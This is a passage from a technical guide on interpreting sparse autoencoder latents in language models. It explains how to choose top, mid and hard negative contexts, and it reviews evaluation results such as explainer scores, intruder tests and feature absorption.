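Bolukbasi and colleagues found some evidence of stable meaning in BERT, but only by looking beyond the top sentences. They split each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single dataset and almost none across all four. The actual shares were 23–30% and 1.9%, respectively. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which a reader would be unlikely to link to a neuron after seeing only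 its top sentences about songs or battles.

### A reading procedure

A reasonable first reading covers 30 top contexts, made up of the 10 strongest after removing duplicates and 20 drawn at random from the strongest 1,000 or the strongest tenth, whichever is smaller. The exact number matters little, because Puri and colleagues found small gains from using more. Keeping the two groups separate helps, because a pattern that holds only in the first may come from copies or outliers.

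Even with only one context per document, many may come from the same part of the corpus, so it helps to record the source of each. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 19% of the text that Puri and colleagues used, so about six of the 30 contexts for a latent unrelated to medicine should come from them. If 25 do, the latent may respond to medical subjects or just to something common in scientific writing. Listing the five strongest contexts from each of the other sources can help to distinguish these possibilities, and follows the advice of Bolukbasi and colleagues to test interpretations on several datasets.

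In each context, the reader should find the token with the highest activation and then read backwards from it. Most current language models process text from left to right, so words after that token can't have affected its activation. The token alone is often not enough to interpret the latent. *SAE Interprets MoE* describes a latent that fires only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. Someone who looked only at the highlighted tokens would describe it as a latent for comparison signs, and would expect it to fire in much code where it doesn't.

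The reader then writes down a provisional pattern and counts how many contexts fit it. When the BERT annotators found a pattern along a random direction, it covered 6.9 of the ten sentences on average, so a pattern that fits seven out of ten contexts is not strong evidence on its own. A second person should therefore read the same contexts without seeing the first person's answer.

Several signs suggest that top contexts are unrepresentative:

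| Sign | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrase precedes the peak in most contexts | Near-copies, or a latent for that phrase | Look for activating contexts without the phrase |
| A few activations are far above the rest | Outliers, or an unusually pure case of the concept | Describe the other contexts first, then see whether the description covers these few |
| The same contexts rank near the top for many unrelated latents | Text with unusual activation vectors | Remove these contexts and read the rest again |
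| Most contexts come from one source | A biased corpus, or a latent specific to that subject | Compare the strongest contexts from other sources |
| The ten strongest fit the pattern but the random 20 don't | A pattern that holds only at the extreme | Look for a broader pattern that covers both groups |

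## Choosing and reading mid contexts

Mid contexts can reveal kinds of text that the top contexts leave out. For example, a latent for instructions might fire more strongly on recipes than on assembly manuals, so the manuals may appear only among the mid contexts. But "the middle" can be defined in different ways, and two reasonable sampling methods can produce sets with no contexts in common.

### Three ways to sample the middle

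Random sampling gives every activating context the same chance of selection. Decile sampling takes equal numbers from each tenth of the ranking. Equal-width sampling divides the range of activation values, from zero to the maximum, into bands of the same width and takes equal numbers from each band. Paulo and colleagues sampled by decile to test descriptions, while Bricken and colleagues drew examples for their human rater from 11 bands of equal width.

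An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a latent fires in 2,000 contexts, and their peak activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so a share e^(−a) of the peaks is above a. The highest peak will be about ln 2,000, or 7.6. The median is ln 2, or 0.69, only 9% of the maximum. Only about 45 contexts exceed half the maximum (3.8), and 53% fall in the lowest tenth of the range, from 0 to 0.76.

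So a context in the middle of the ranking is nowhere near the middle of the range:

| Definition of the middle | Peak activation | Share of the maximum | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth and sixth deciles | 0.51–0.92 | 7–12% | 400 |
| Sixth of eleven equal-width bands | 3.5–4.1 | 45–55% | about 32 |

All 32 contexts in the middle band are among the 63 strongest, well inside the top decile, so someone who reads only that band learns about strong activations but not typical ones.

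Random sampling and decile sampling are nearly the same method. Each decile holds the same number of contexts, so taking four from each also gives every context an equal chance of selection. Decile sampling only ensures that every decile is represented, whereas a random sample of 40 misses the top decile about 1.5% of the time and a random sample of 10 misses it 35% of the time. With either method, a sample of 40 from the invented latent contains on average one context above half the maximum. The two highest of the 11 equal-width bands hold only three contexts between them, so taking up to four from each band gives about 39 contexts, of which about 17 exceed half the maximum.

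Equal-width bands also depend on a single number, the maximum. If one odd context reached 15, the upper half of the range would start at 7.5 and contain only one or two contexts. Enlarging the corpus to 20,000 contexts from the same distribution would also raise the expected maximum, to 9.9, and shift all the bands upwards, while the decile boundaries would stay about where they were.

Decile sampling is therefore better for finding out what the latent usually fires on, and equal-width sampling for seeing how the text changes as activation rises. A real latent's peak activations can differ a lot from an exponential distribution, so it's worth plotting them before choosing a rule. The store should record the sampling rule and each context's rank and activation.

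### How sampling changes descriptions

Paulo and colleagues tested whether the explainer writes better descriptions when given contexts beyond the top ones. They used more than 500 latents from the 131k SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. For each latent, they gave the explainer 40 activating contexts: the strongest, a random sample, or equal numbers from different quantiles. The test set contained 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 in which the latent was inactive.

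Each description received three scores. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt fit the description. In detection, it judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the excerpt. The embedding score measures how well textual similarity to the description separates excerpts where the latent fires from those where it doesn't. The table gives the median scores for each way of choosing the contexts.

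| Contexts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers per quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Random description, as a baseline | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Broader sampling raised fuzzing scores by 0.03 to 0.04 and detection scores by 0.02. These gains are small compared with the differences between latents, since the middle half of the latents spanned about 0.2 on both scores. They are about as large as the gain from showing the explainer 40 contexts instead of 10, which raised both medians by 0.03, and they require nothing extra once the contexts are in the store. Quantile and random sampling scored almost the same, as one would expect, since both give each context an equal chance of being chosen. The experiment didn't test equal-width bands.

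Top contexts do better than broad sampling on embedding scores. One possible reason is that they produce more concise and specific descriptions. A short phrase about one subject may resemble relevant text more closely than a long sentence that lists several uses of a word. The differences are again small, but the advantage of broad sampling depends partly on the test.

The overall detection score also understates the change in sensitivity. With equal numbers of activating and silent contexts, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a fall in one offsets a rise in the other. In an invented example, a description with a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.92 scores 0.72, and one with a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.86 scores 0.74. The scores differ by only 0.02, but the first description misses 48% of activating contexts and the second misses 38%.

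Descriptions written from top contexts show a shift of this kind, with higher specificity and lower sensitivity. Paulo and colleagues found that the sensitivity of these descriptions fell as the activating contexts became weaker. Sensitivity also fell for descriptions written from random and quantile samples, but less steeply. These broader descriptions were more sensitive to the weaker contexts but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well.

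This test favors broad sampling because it draws activating contexts equally from every decile, as quantile sampling does. Paulo and colleagues point out that the advantage would disappear if they scored only the strongest contexts. The test is still fair if a description is supposed to predict when the latent fires, because most of the cases it has to predict are weak activations. But if a researcher plans to use the latent only to flag activations above a high threshold, a description that fits the strong contexts may be enough.

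### The buffer and food latents

The averages cover some latents for which broad sampling helps and others for which it does serious harm. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each.

A latent in layer 8 fires most strongly on text about buffers. Given the top contexts, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. That description scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Given contexts from the whole distribution, the explainer produced a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection.

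A reader comparing the two descriptions might suspect a simpler explanation, that the latent responds to words beginning with "buff". The top contexts alone wouldn't suggest this, because a latent for the concept of a buffer would fire on them too. The contexts about film buffs favour the spelling over the concept, because a film buff doesn't separate or protect anything. The broader description still mentions cushions and zones, perhaps because of phrases like "buffer zone". Someone could test the spelling explanation with sentences about cushions that don't contain "buff".

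For a latent in layer 32, the same change made the description much worse. From the top contexts, the explainer wrote that the latent responds to food and events involving food, often with mentions of leftovers. This description scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. From the broader sample, the explainer wrote that the latent responds to tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which fits nearly any English sentence. This description scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, hardly better than a random description.

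The food latent mostly responds to food at lower activations too. The explainer failed to find this pattern in the weaker contexts, but the scorer could recognise most of them as food text once it had the description. The test set had 100 activating and 100 silent contexts, so a detection accuracy of 0.89 means 178 correct answers. Even if all 100 silent contexts were classified correctly, the scorer must have accepted at least 78 activating ones. At most ten of those came from the top decile, so the food description fitted at least 68 of the 90 contexts from the other nine deciles.

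The same arithmetic gives a different result for the buffer latent, whose detection accuracy of 0.74 means 148 correct answers. Random text rarely mentions buffers, so the scorer probably rejected nearly all the silent contexts. If so, it accepted only about half of the activating ones. For this latent, the weaker contexts did contain text that the top description excluded.

Two examples can't show how often each problem occurs, especially since Paulo and colleagues chose them to illustrate the extremes. But they do suggest forming a hypothesis from the top contexts and then checking it against the mid contexts, which is easier than looking for a pattern in a mixed set from the start. This check would have revealed Buffy for the buffer latent and confirmed the first guess for the food latent.

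### The intruder test

A description can score low either because the latent's contexts share no pattern or because the explainer missed the pattern, as it did with the food latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the explainer from the test. They choose one decile of a latent's activating contexts at random and draw four 32-token excerpts from it. They add a fifth excerpt, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. A person or a language model then tries to pick out the intruder.

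The program highlights the activating tokens in the four genuine excerpts. The intruder has none, so the program highlights about as many of its tokens at random to keep the missing highlights from identifying it. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a higher rate means the four excerpts have something recognisable in common, even if nobody can put it into words.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder in 65% of all trials and 78% of those in the highest deciles. Someone who sees the pattern in a share p of trials and guesses in the rest would have an accuracy of p + (1 − p)/5, so these figures correspond to seeing it in about 56% and 73% of trials. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order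 (correlation 0.85), though they generally scored higher with the human judges.

Accuracy was lower for weaker activations, with the highest decile scoring up to 20% above the lowest. But accuracy in the lowest decile was still well above chance, so weak activations are not simply noise, at least in these SAEs. For the most interpretable latents (overall accuracy above 80%), accuracy stayed above 75% at every activation level. For less interpretable latents, it fell more sharply in the lower deciles.

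Spotting the intruder is easier than telling the latent's text from text that closely resembles it. The intruder is an unrelated excerpt, so the subject shared by the other excerpts is often enough to identify it. The human judges saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent, or one or two per decile, so their results by decile are informative only when averaged across latents. It's unclear how far the figures apply to larger models.

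A more basic limit is that the four genuine excerpts always come from the same decile, so a latent could pass in every decile while responding to recipes in the top one and football in the bottom one. To check for such changes, Paulo and Belrose ran a second version of the test in which all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile.

If a latent has one meaning and is either on or off, its strong and weak contexts should look alike, and accuracy at picking the odd one out of five should stay near chance, which is 20%. If a latent measures the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. Finding one strong context among four weak ones should also be about as easy as finding one weak context among four strong ones.

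The results matched neither prediction. Llama 3.1 70B did best when four excerpts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest, but it still found the intruder only 51% of the time. When most of the excerpts were weak, it essentially never did better than chance. With one strong excerpt among four weak ones, it found the intruder only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

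This asymmetry would make sense if strong contexts resemble one another and weak ones vary. Suppose the strong contexts are all recipes, and the weak ones include a recipe, a manual, a timetable and a match report. A match report is easy to spot among four recipes. But if a strong recipe is added to those four weak contexts, the judge is more likely to pick the match report or the timetable, because the set already contains a recipe. The judge would then choose the strong context less often than chance, as happened here.

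Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both binary and limited to one meaning, and they see no clear evidence of latents that purely measure degree. The first conclusion may be slightly overstated, because strong contexts could contain more highlighted tokens than weak ones, and a judge could use that difference even if the meaning were the same. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that mid contexts show the same meaning as top contexts, only more weakly.

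### What a weak activation means

A weakly activating context may not fit the pattern in the top contexts for three main reasons, and one latent can show all three. The context may be a weaker instance of the same concept, like a manual that gives instructions less directly than a recipe. The latent may have a second meaning that appears mainly at low activations. Or the activation may come from interference, in which an unrelated concept's direction overlaps with the latent's.

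*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about the work of Templeton and colleagues, criticises naming latents after their strongest examples. Its main example is a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet known for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the post, most of this latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, and the name fits only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total by the post's estimate from a graph.

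A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* agrees that the strongest examples shouldn't determine a latent's name, but argues that activation strength matters too. Removing small activations harms the model's predictions, but less than removing large ones does. The reply suggests weighting by strength, so that the bridge's share would be the sum of activations on text about the bridge divided by the sum of all activations. Bricken and colleagues made a similar calculation for their Arabic latent and found that most of the total activation came from Arabic text.

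Weighting contexts by peak activation helps a name that fits only the strongest ones, but such a name may still leave most of the activation unexplained. In the invented exponential example, the strongest 10% of contexts account for 33% of the total peak activation, so a name that fitted only those would leave two thirds unexplained. The weaker half of the contexts accounts for 15%. A reader could reasonably give weak contexts less weight, but ignoring everything outside the strongest 10% would be hard to justify.

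To tell the three explanations apart, a reader can start with the weak contexts that don't fit the description and look for a pattern among those alone:

| Explanation | What the weak contexts look like | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker instance | Most express the concept partly or indirectly | Ratings of the concept rise steadily with activation when the rater can't see the activations |
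| Second meaning | Those that don't fit share another pattern | Removing the latent makes the model's predictions worse on this text too |
| Interference | Those that don't fit share no pattern, or only one that another latent already represents | Removing the latent makes little difference, or improves predictions |

Text alone often can't separate a second meaning from interference. If the latent's direction overlaps with the direction for football, football reports will appear again and again among its weak contexts and look just like a second meaning. One check is to see which other latents fire on the same token. Suppose the products in the encoder add up to 1.4 and the threshold is 1, so the latent fires at 0.4. A football latent fires at 12 on the same token, and each unit of its direction adds 0.075 to the sum. It therefore contributes 0.9, and without it the sum would be 0.5 and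 the latent would stay silent. (This treats the SAE's reconstruction as exact, so it is only an estimate.)

That calculation shows why the latent fired, but not whether the overlap is useful to the model. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Hebrew script also fires weakly on other text, especially languages with other non-Latin scripts. The directions for two scripts may overlap because the model treats the scripts alike, in which case the weak activations reflect a real similarity.

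A researcher can test whether an activation is useful by setting it to zero, running the rest of the model and seeing how its predictions change. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic latent. In contexts where it was about half as active as in the strongest ones, removing it still made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, though by less than at full strength. But half strength may still be unusually high. In the exponential example, only about 2% of contexts reach it, so this result is little evidence about the latent's most common activations.

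The same method can show that an apparently mistaken activation is useful to the model. The DNA latent fires on "5'-", a marker that comes before a DNA sequence but isn't part of one. Removing the latent there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed. A description that includes the start of a sequence would therefore be more accurate than one that treats the marker as an error.

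Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of their language model from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and found a latent for Arabic script whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. At activations between 0 and 1, the new latent was more specific to Arabic than the original. Some of the original latent's weak activations on other text therefore seem to come from chance in one training run, which fits interference better than a second meaning. However, they suspected that some additional meanings remain hidden at low activations.

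### Reading a mid store

A few mid contexts can show that a description is too narrow, but they can't measure how often it fails. If a description fits half the contexts in a decile, four contexts drawn from that decile will all fit 6% of the time, and if it fits 80%, all four will fit 41% of the time. With ten contexts per decile, the standard error is still 16 percentage points when half of them fit. Pooling the lower five deciles gives 50 contexts and reduces the standard error to 7 points, which is enough to distinguish a description that usually fits from one that usually doesn't.

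A reader who already has a hypothesis tends to see support for it in every context, so the contexts should be in random order, with their activations hidden and some contexts where the latent is inactive mixed in. The reader marks each as fitting, not fitting or unclear before seeing the activations. If the description appears to fit 60% of the weakly active contexts and 5% of the inactive ones, it matches a real pattern in the latent's activations. The broad description of the food latent would have failed this check, because prepositions and articles appear in almost any excerpt.

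It helps to list the token with the highest activation in each context, grouped by decile. For the buffer latent, the list might show "buffer" near the top and "buffs" or "Buffy" further down. Paulo and Belrose have some indirect evidence that these tokens matter. When they used a small model to compare whole excerpts by similarity, the comparison barely separated the deciles, except for the highest. They suspect that the surrounding text is similar across deciles while the active tokens differ, and that their model couldn't use the highlighting.

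Finally, an activation can look weak only because of where the excerpt ends. Suppose a latent that responds to recipes fires at 0.8 on the last words of a 32-token excerpt and at 7 a few words later. The program labels the excerpt a mid context, and a reader sees the lead-up to a recipe but no recipe. Checking the latent's activations on either side of the excerpt reveals these cases. If there are many, the researcher can rank contexts by their peak activation over a longer stretch of text and centre each excerpt on that peak.

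## Choosing negative contexts

Mid contexts can show that a description is too narrow, but only negative contexts can show that it is too broad. The useful ones fit the description but don't activate the latent. Most text that doesn't activate the latent fits no plausible description of it, so a reader has to search for useful negative contexts. Some of these also mislead, because a latent can fail to activate on text that expresses its concept.

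### Why activating contexts can't rule out a broad description

*SAEExplainer* describes a latent that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. An earlier automatic description of it was "third-person singular verbs". Every context that activates the latent fits that description, because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb. The same contexts also fit "verbs" and "English words". In general, if all of a latent's activating contexts fit one description, they also fit any broader description, so collecting more of them cannot show that a description is too broad.

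The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 post on automated descriptions, considers a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Here are three descriptions of it, checked against four invented contexts:

| Context | Latent | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't stop for lunch | fires | fits | fits | fits |
| She won't stop singing | fires | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
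| The bus stop was empty | silent | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| Mortgage rates rose again | silent | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

"She won't stop singing" rules out the narrowest description, and "The bus stop was empty" rules out the broadest. The sentences about lunch and mortgage rates are consistent with all three, so they don't help a reader choose. A negative context is useful only if the remaining descriptions make different predictions about it, so it makes sense to write down two or three candidate descriptions before looking for negatives.

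### Why random negatives rarely help

Suppose a latent fires on a certain word in only one setting, and the word occurs once in 10,000 tokens. A set of 100 random excerpts of 32 tokens contains 3,200 tokens, so the chance that the word appears in it at all is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,200 ≈ 27%.

In the other 73% of cases, none of the 100 negatives contains the word, so the explanations "this word" and "this word in one setting" both look perfectly specific. When the word does appear, it usually appears only once. Random sampling would take about 6,250 excerpts to collect 20 that contain the word, while a direct search of 10 million tokens would find about 1,000 occurrences.

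Paulo and colleagues make the same point about their own tests. Most of their latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen contexts where a latent doesn't fire are very diverse and can't show whether it responds to a token everywhere or only in a specific context. They expect methods that rely heavily on activating contexts to become less precise as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

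Random sampling can still produce hard negatives when a latent fires on a very common word. A word that makes up 1% of all tokens appears in about 27% of random 32-token excerpts. This probably explains an odd result from Paulo and colleagues. One latent fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento", and the explainer described it as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 in fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens, but only 0.43 in detection, where it judges whole excerpts. The description identified the right kind of word but was too vague about its context, so the scorer wrongly accepted an excerpt containing "is better in the long run", where the latent did not fire.

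Random negatives are still useful for quickly identifying descriptions that fit almost any text, like the one about prepositions and articles for the food latent. But they are a poor test of any description that is roughly right.

### The same token with the latent silent

The hard negatives that are easiest to find contain the token on which the latent usually peaks. The researcher lists the peak tokens from the top and mid stores, finds every other occurrence of them in the corpus, and keeps the excerpts in which the latent does not fire. If the latent fires on 100 of a word's 1,000 occurrences, up to 900 excerpts remain. A random 20 of these will show the common uses of the word that do not activate the latent. The search should cover variants, because many models use different tokens for "stop", "Stop" and "stop" with a space before it.

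It also helps to keep the setting and change the token. For the "stop" latent, "don't leave" and "won't answer" would show whether it responds to refusals in general. For the latent that fires on "<=" in a binary search, the two kinds of negative context would be "<=" in other code and binary searches that use a different comparison operator.

Sometimes the search finds no occurrences of a token on which the latent is silent. If the latent fires on all of 100 randomly chosen occurrences, it is probably silent on less than 3% of the token's occurrences, since a 3% rate would produce at least one silent case in 100 about 95% of the time. The token alone may then be the right description of the latent.

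EleutherAI devised a quick test for GPT-2 latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. The researchers selected latents whose top 80% of activations included at most twenty different tokens. For each of those tokens, they made two sequences by placing it among 19 random tokens, then counted how many sequences still activated the latent. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from alternate layers, a substantial portion of those in the earlier layers didn't depend on context. Scrambled text is unlike the text in the corpus, so a latent that activates on it doesn't need a sensible context, but a latent that doesn't activate might need only ordinary grammar.

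### Contexts from similar latents

EleutherAI's post also introduced a way to find negatives without guessing the relevant contrast. Latents with similar decoder directions often have related meanings. The method therefore finds the latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to the target latent's, and uses their contexts as counterexamples to the target's description.

The method uses feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one broad concept among several latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of "mathematics" splitting into latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. The algebra latent's top contexts would all fit the description "mathematics". Contexts that activate the geometry latent but not the algebra latent would show that this description is too broad.

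The main difficulty is that similar latents often fire together. A page on analytic geometry might activate both the target latent and a similar one, so it can't serve as a negative example for the target. EleutherAI acknowledged that its method didn't account for this thoroughly and left the results in an appendix for that reason. A researcher with the full activation record can remove these mislabelled cases by keeping only contexts where the target latent is inactive. The following year, Paulo and colleagues still described the method only as a potential approach, though they cited other work in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't be used to distinguish between very similar latents.

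A latent's nearest neighbour may also be no closer than chance. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. Among 131,071 random directions, the one closest to a given latent would have a similarity of about 0.07. Contexts from a neighbour at that level are little better than random negatives, so the store should record the similarity along with each context.

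### Contexts with similar text

A third source of hard negatives is an embedding model, which turns a whole excerpt into a vector so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Splitting 10 million tokens into 32-token excerpts gives 312,500 excerpts, which the researcher has to embed only once and can then reuse in the search for each latent's negatives.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses embedding similarity to choose negatives for crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn one dictionary for two models. The researchers joined all of a latent's activating examples into one string, embedded it with a small model, and took as negatives the closest excerpts that didn't activate the latent. They call the resulting test strictly harder than one with random negatives.

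Joining the activating examples into one string before embedding them saves time, but it mixes together the meanings of a latent that has more than one. If half of the examples are recipes and half are football reports, the closest non-activating text may be about neither. Many embedding models also cut off long inputs, so the embedding of thirty joined excerpts may cover only the first few. Finding the nearest non-activating excerpt for each activating example separately avoids both problems.

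Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore the possibility that a latent has several meanings. Their method centres on testing descriptions against close negative sentences, which they find using similarity. They report that these sentences refute wrong descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods.

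Ma and colleagues also replace the usual single sentence with a structured description made up of components, which a tree-based explainer refines over several rounds. They report that both changes improve the descriptions. Separate components should also make it easier to learn from a negative context. Suppose a latent's description has one component for recipes and another for football. A researcher can then test the first with restaurant menus and the second with rugby reports. If the description matches rugby reports that don't activate the latent, the researcher knows to narrow the football component and leave the other alone. If the description were the single sentence "recipes and sports reports", it would be harder to tell which part was wrong.

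Each kind of negative exposes a different mistake:

| Kind of negative | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A description that fits almost anything | Rarely contains the relevant word or subject |
| Same token | A missing condition about the setting | May not exist if the latent fires on every occurrence |
| Similar latent | A category that covers several latents | The nearest latent may be unrelated |
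| Similar text | A subject mistaken for the trigger | The embedding may ignore the detail that matters |

A sensible store would hold about 20 of each, in separate groups. The separation matters because a search through enough text will find a counterexample to almost any description. A description that wrongly accepts only one excerpt in 1,000 would still accept about 310 of the 312,500 above. A reader who saw 20 of these without knowing how the researcher found them would think the description much worse than it is.

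### Scores with random and hard negatives

Delisle and Tan tested the same descriptions against random negatives and against hard negatives, which are contexts where the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each of eight language models and randomly sampled 100 active latents from each SAE. They gave the explainer up to ten top contexts and five from each quarter of the activation range, but no negatives. A second model, the scorer, then judged up to 50 activating contexts, 50 random negatives and 50 hard negatives. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B alternated as explainer and scorer.

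The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that the scorer rates a random activating context above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
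| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Scores fell in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.115 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.078 with Mistral. The descriptions lost 39% and 30% of their advantage over the chance score of 0.5, respectively. They still did better than chance, so they contain a little information that separates a latent from its neighbours.

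Hard negatives also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 0.110 to 0.067 with Qwen as the explainer and from 0.087 to 0.075 with Mistral. Some leads disappeared entirely. With random negatives and Qwen as the explainer, Gemma-2-9B beat GPT-2 by 0.08. With hard negatives, the two were level. A comparison of these two models that used only random negatives would have suggested that the Gemma-2-9B latents have much better descriptions, when the scorer may only have been better at excluding unrelated text. (With one SAE and 100 latents per model, small differences in the table could be due to chance.)

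Because the explainer never saw a negative context, these results can't show whether negatives would have helped it write better descriptions.

### Showing negatives to the explainer

The most direct evidence on choosing negative contexts comes from image models. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) discusses a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so many of the neuron's top images show cats, and a model that sees only the top images may label the neuron "cat". Similarly, a spiderweb neuron can end up labeled "spider".

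To prevent this, Bouanani and colleagues pair each strongly activating image with a contrastive one. They choose the image most similar to the activating image, according to an embedding model, among all those that activate the neuron less than its average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. They then show a vision-language model both sets, each in a grid, and ask for concepts present in the activating images and absent from the others. They report that the resulting labels are more specific and more faithful to the neuron than labels from activating images alone.

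The cutoff would work differently for a typical language-model latent. A neuron's average activation may be well above zero, so an image that falls below the average can still activate the neuron somewhat. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000 with a mean strength of 2, its average activation is only 0.002, and nearly every token below that average doesn't activate the latent at all.

Their second method uses the contrastive images to choose among candidate labels. Suppose the embedding of a photo of a cat in a carton has a component of 0.6 in the "carton" direction and 0.8 in the "cat" direction, and the two are perpendicular. The label "cat" fits better. The embedding v⁻ of the contrastive photo points in the "cat" direction, and the method subtracts part of the overlap from the original embedding v⁺:

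v = v⁺ − γ (v⁺ · v⁻) v⁻

The researcher chooses γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the "cat" component falls to 0.4 while "carton" stays at 0.6, so "carton" becomes the better label.

Subtracting too much can weaken the target concept when it overlaps with the one being subtracted. If a neuron responds to kittens, and the "kitten" and "cat" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, then γ = 1 removes everything along "cat" and leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the original component along "kitten". Bouanani and colleagues therefore leave γ adjustable. They also criticise FALCON, an earlier method, for deleting any label found in both sets, because a shared concept can still be partly relevant.

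An explainer that reads text could overcorrect in the same way. For the latent that fires on "living room" in English but not in French, the best negatives are French sentences about living rooms. An explainer that relies too heavily on them might leave out living rooms and write "English text". The prompt should also include random negatives, because most of them are in English and would show that this explanation is wrong.

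Bouanani and colleagues tested convolutional networks and SAEs on image-text models, so their results may not carry over fully to language. The same underlying problem arises in language, though, because words occur together just as cats and cartons do in images.

### When the latent is silent but the concept is present

When a latent does not fire on a context that fits its description, the description may be too broad. Or a more specific latent may have fired instead, or the activation may have fallen just short of the threshold.

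The first of these is called **feature absorption**. Jin and colleagues describe a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short" or "small", because latents for those words fire instead. They say a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs.

Training SAEs to be sparse encourages absorption. Suppose the activation vector for "short" has a component of 3 in the "starts with S" direction and 4 in a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. If the SAE has a latent for each direction, their activations are 3 and 4, and a penalty of λ per unit of activation adds up to 7λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the combined vector, it can reconstruct the vector equally well by itself with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. In a TopK SAE, the change uses one fewer of the k latents allowed to be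 active. Training therefore favours keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", and Jin and colleagues prove that this holds for any such pair of directions in both kinds of SAE.

Absorption makes it harder to collect hard negatives. In the example, the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 with the "starts with S" direction, so a search for similar latents would find it immediately, and sentences with "short" would be used as counterexamples even though the word starts with S. Some of Delisle and Tan's hard negatives may be of this kind. If so, part of the fall in scores comes from absorption and not from overly broad descriptions.

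To check for absorption, a researcher can find the other latents that fire on the token expressing the concept and multiply each one's activation by its cosine similarity with the target latent, assuming unit-length decoder directions. For "short", this gives 5 × 0.6 = 3, the activation that the general latent would otherwise have had. A result near the target's usual activation suggests that the other latent is supplying the target's contribution. The pattern should also be systematic, with the target failing to fire on nearly every "short" but firing on "shirt" and "sand".

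Firing patterns alone aren't enough to show that two latents represent related concepts. Some methods treat one latent as a special case of another if it fires only when the other does, and Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that these methods often link unrelated concepts. Looking at whole excerpts would make such mistakes more likely, because a latent that fires often is active somewhere in nearly every excerpt, whatever the text is about.

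Small changes in wording can also stop a latent from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts that contain a noun with versions that add an adjective, and studies the latents that fire on the first but not the second. Adding "wooden" to "chair" doesn't remove the chair, so a researcher who edits an activating sentence to create a negative can't assume that the edit removed the concept. The paper also finds tentative evidence that ordinary automatic descriptions capture these latents somewhat less well than those that stay active.

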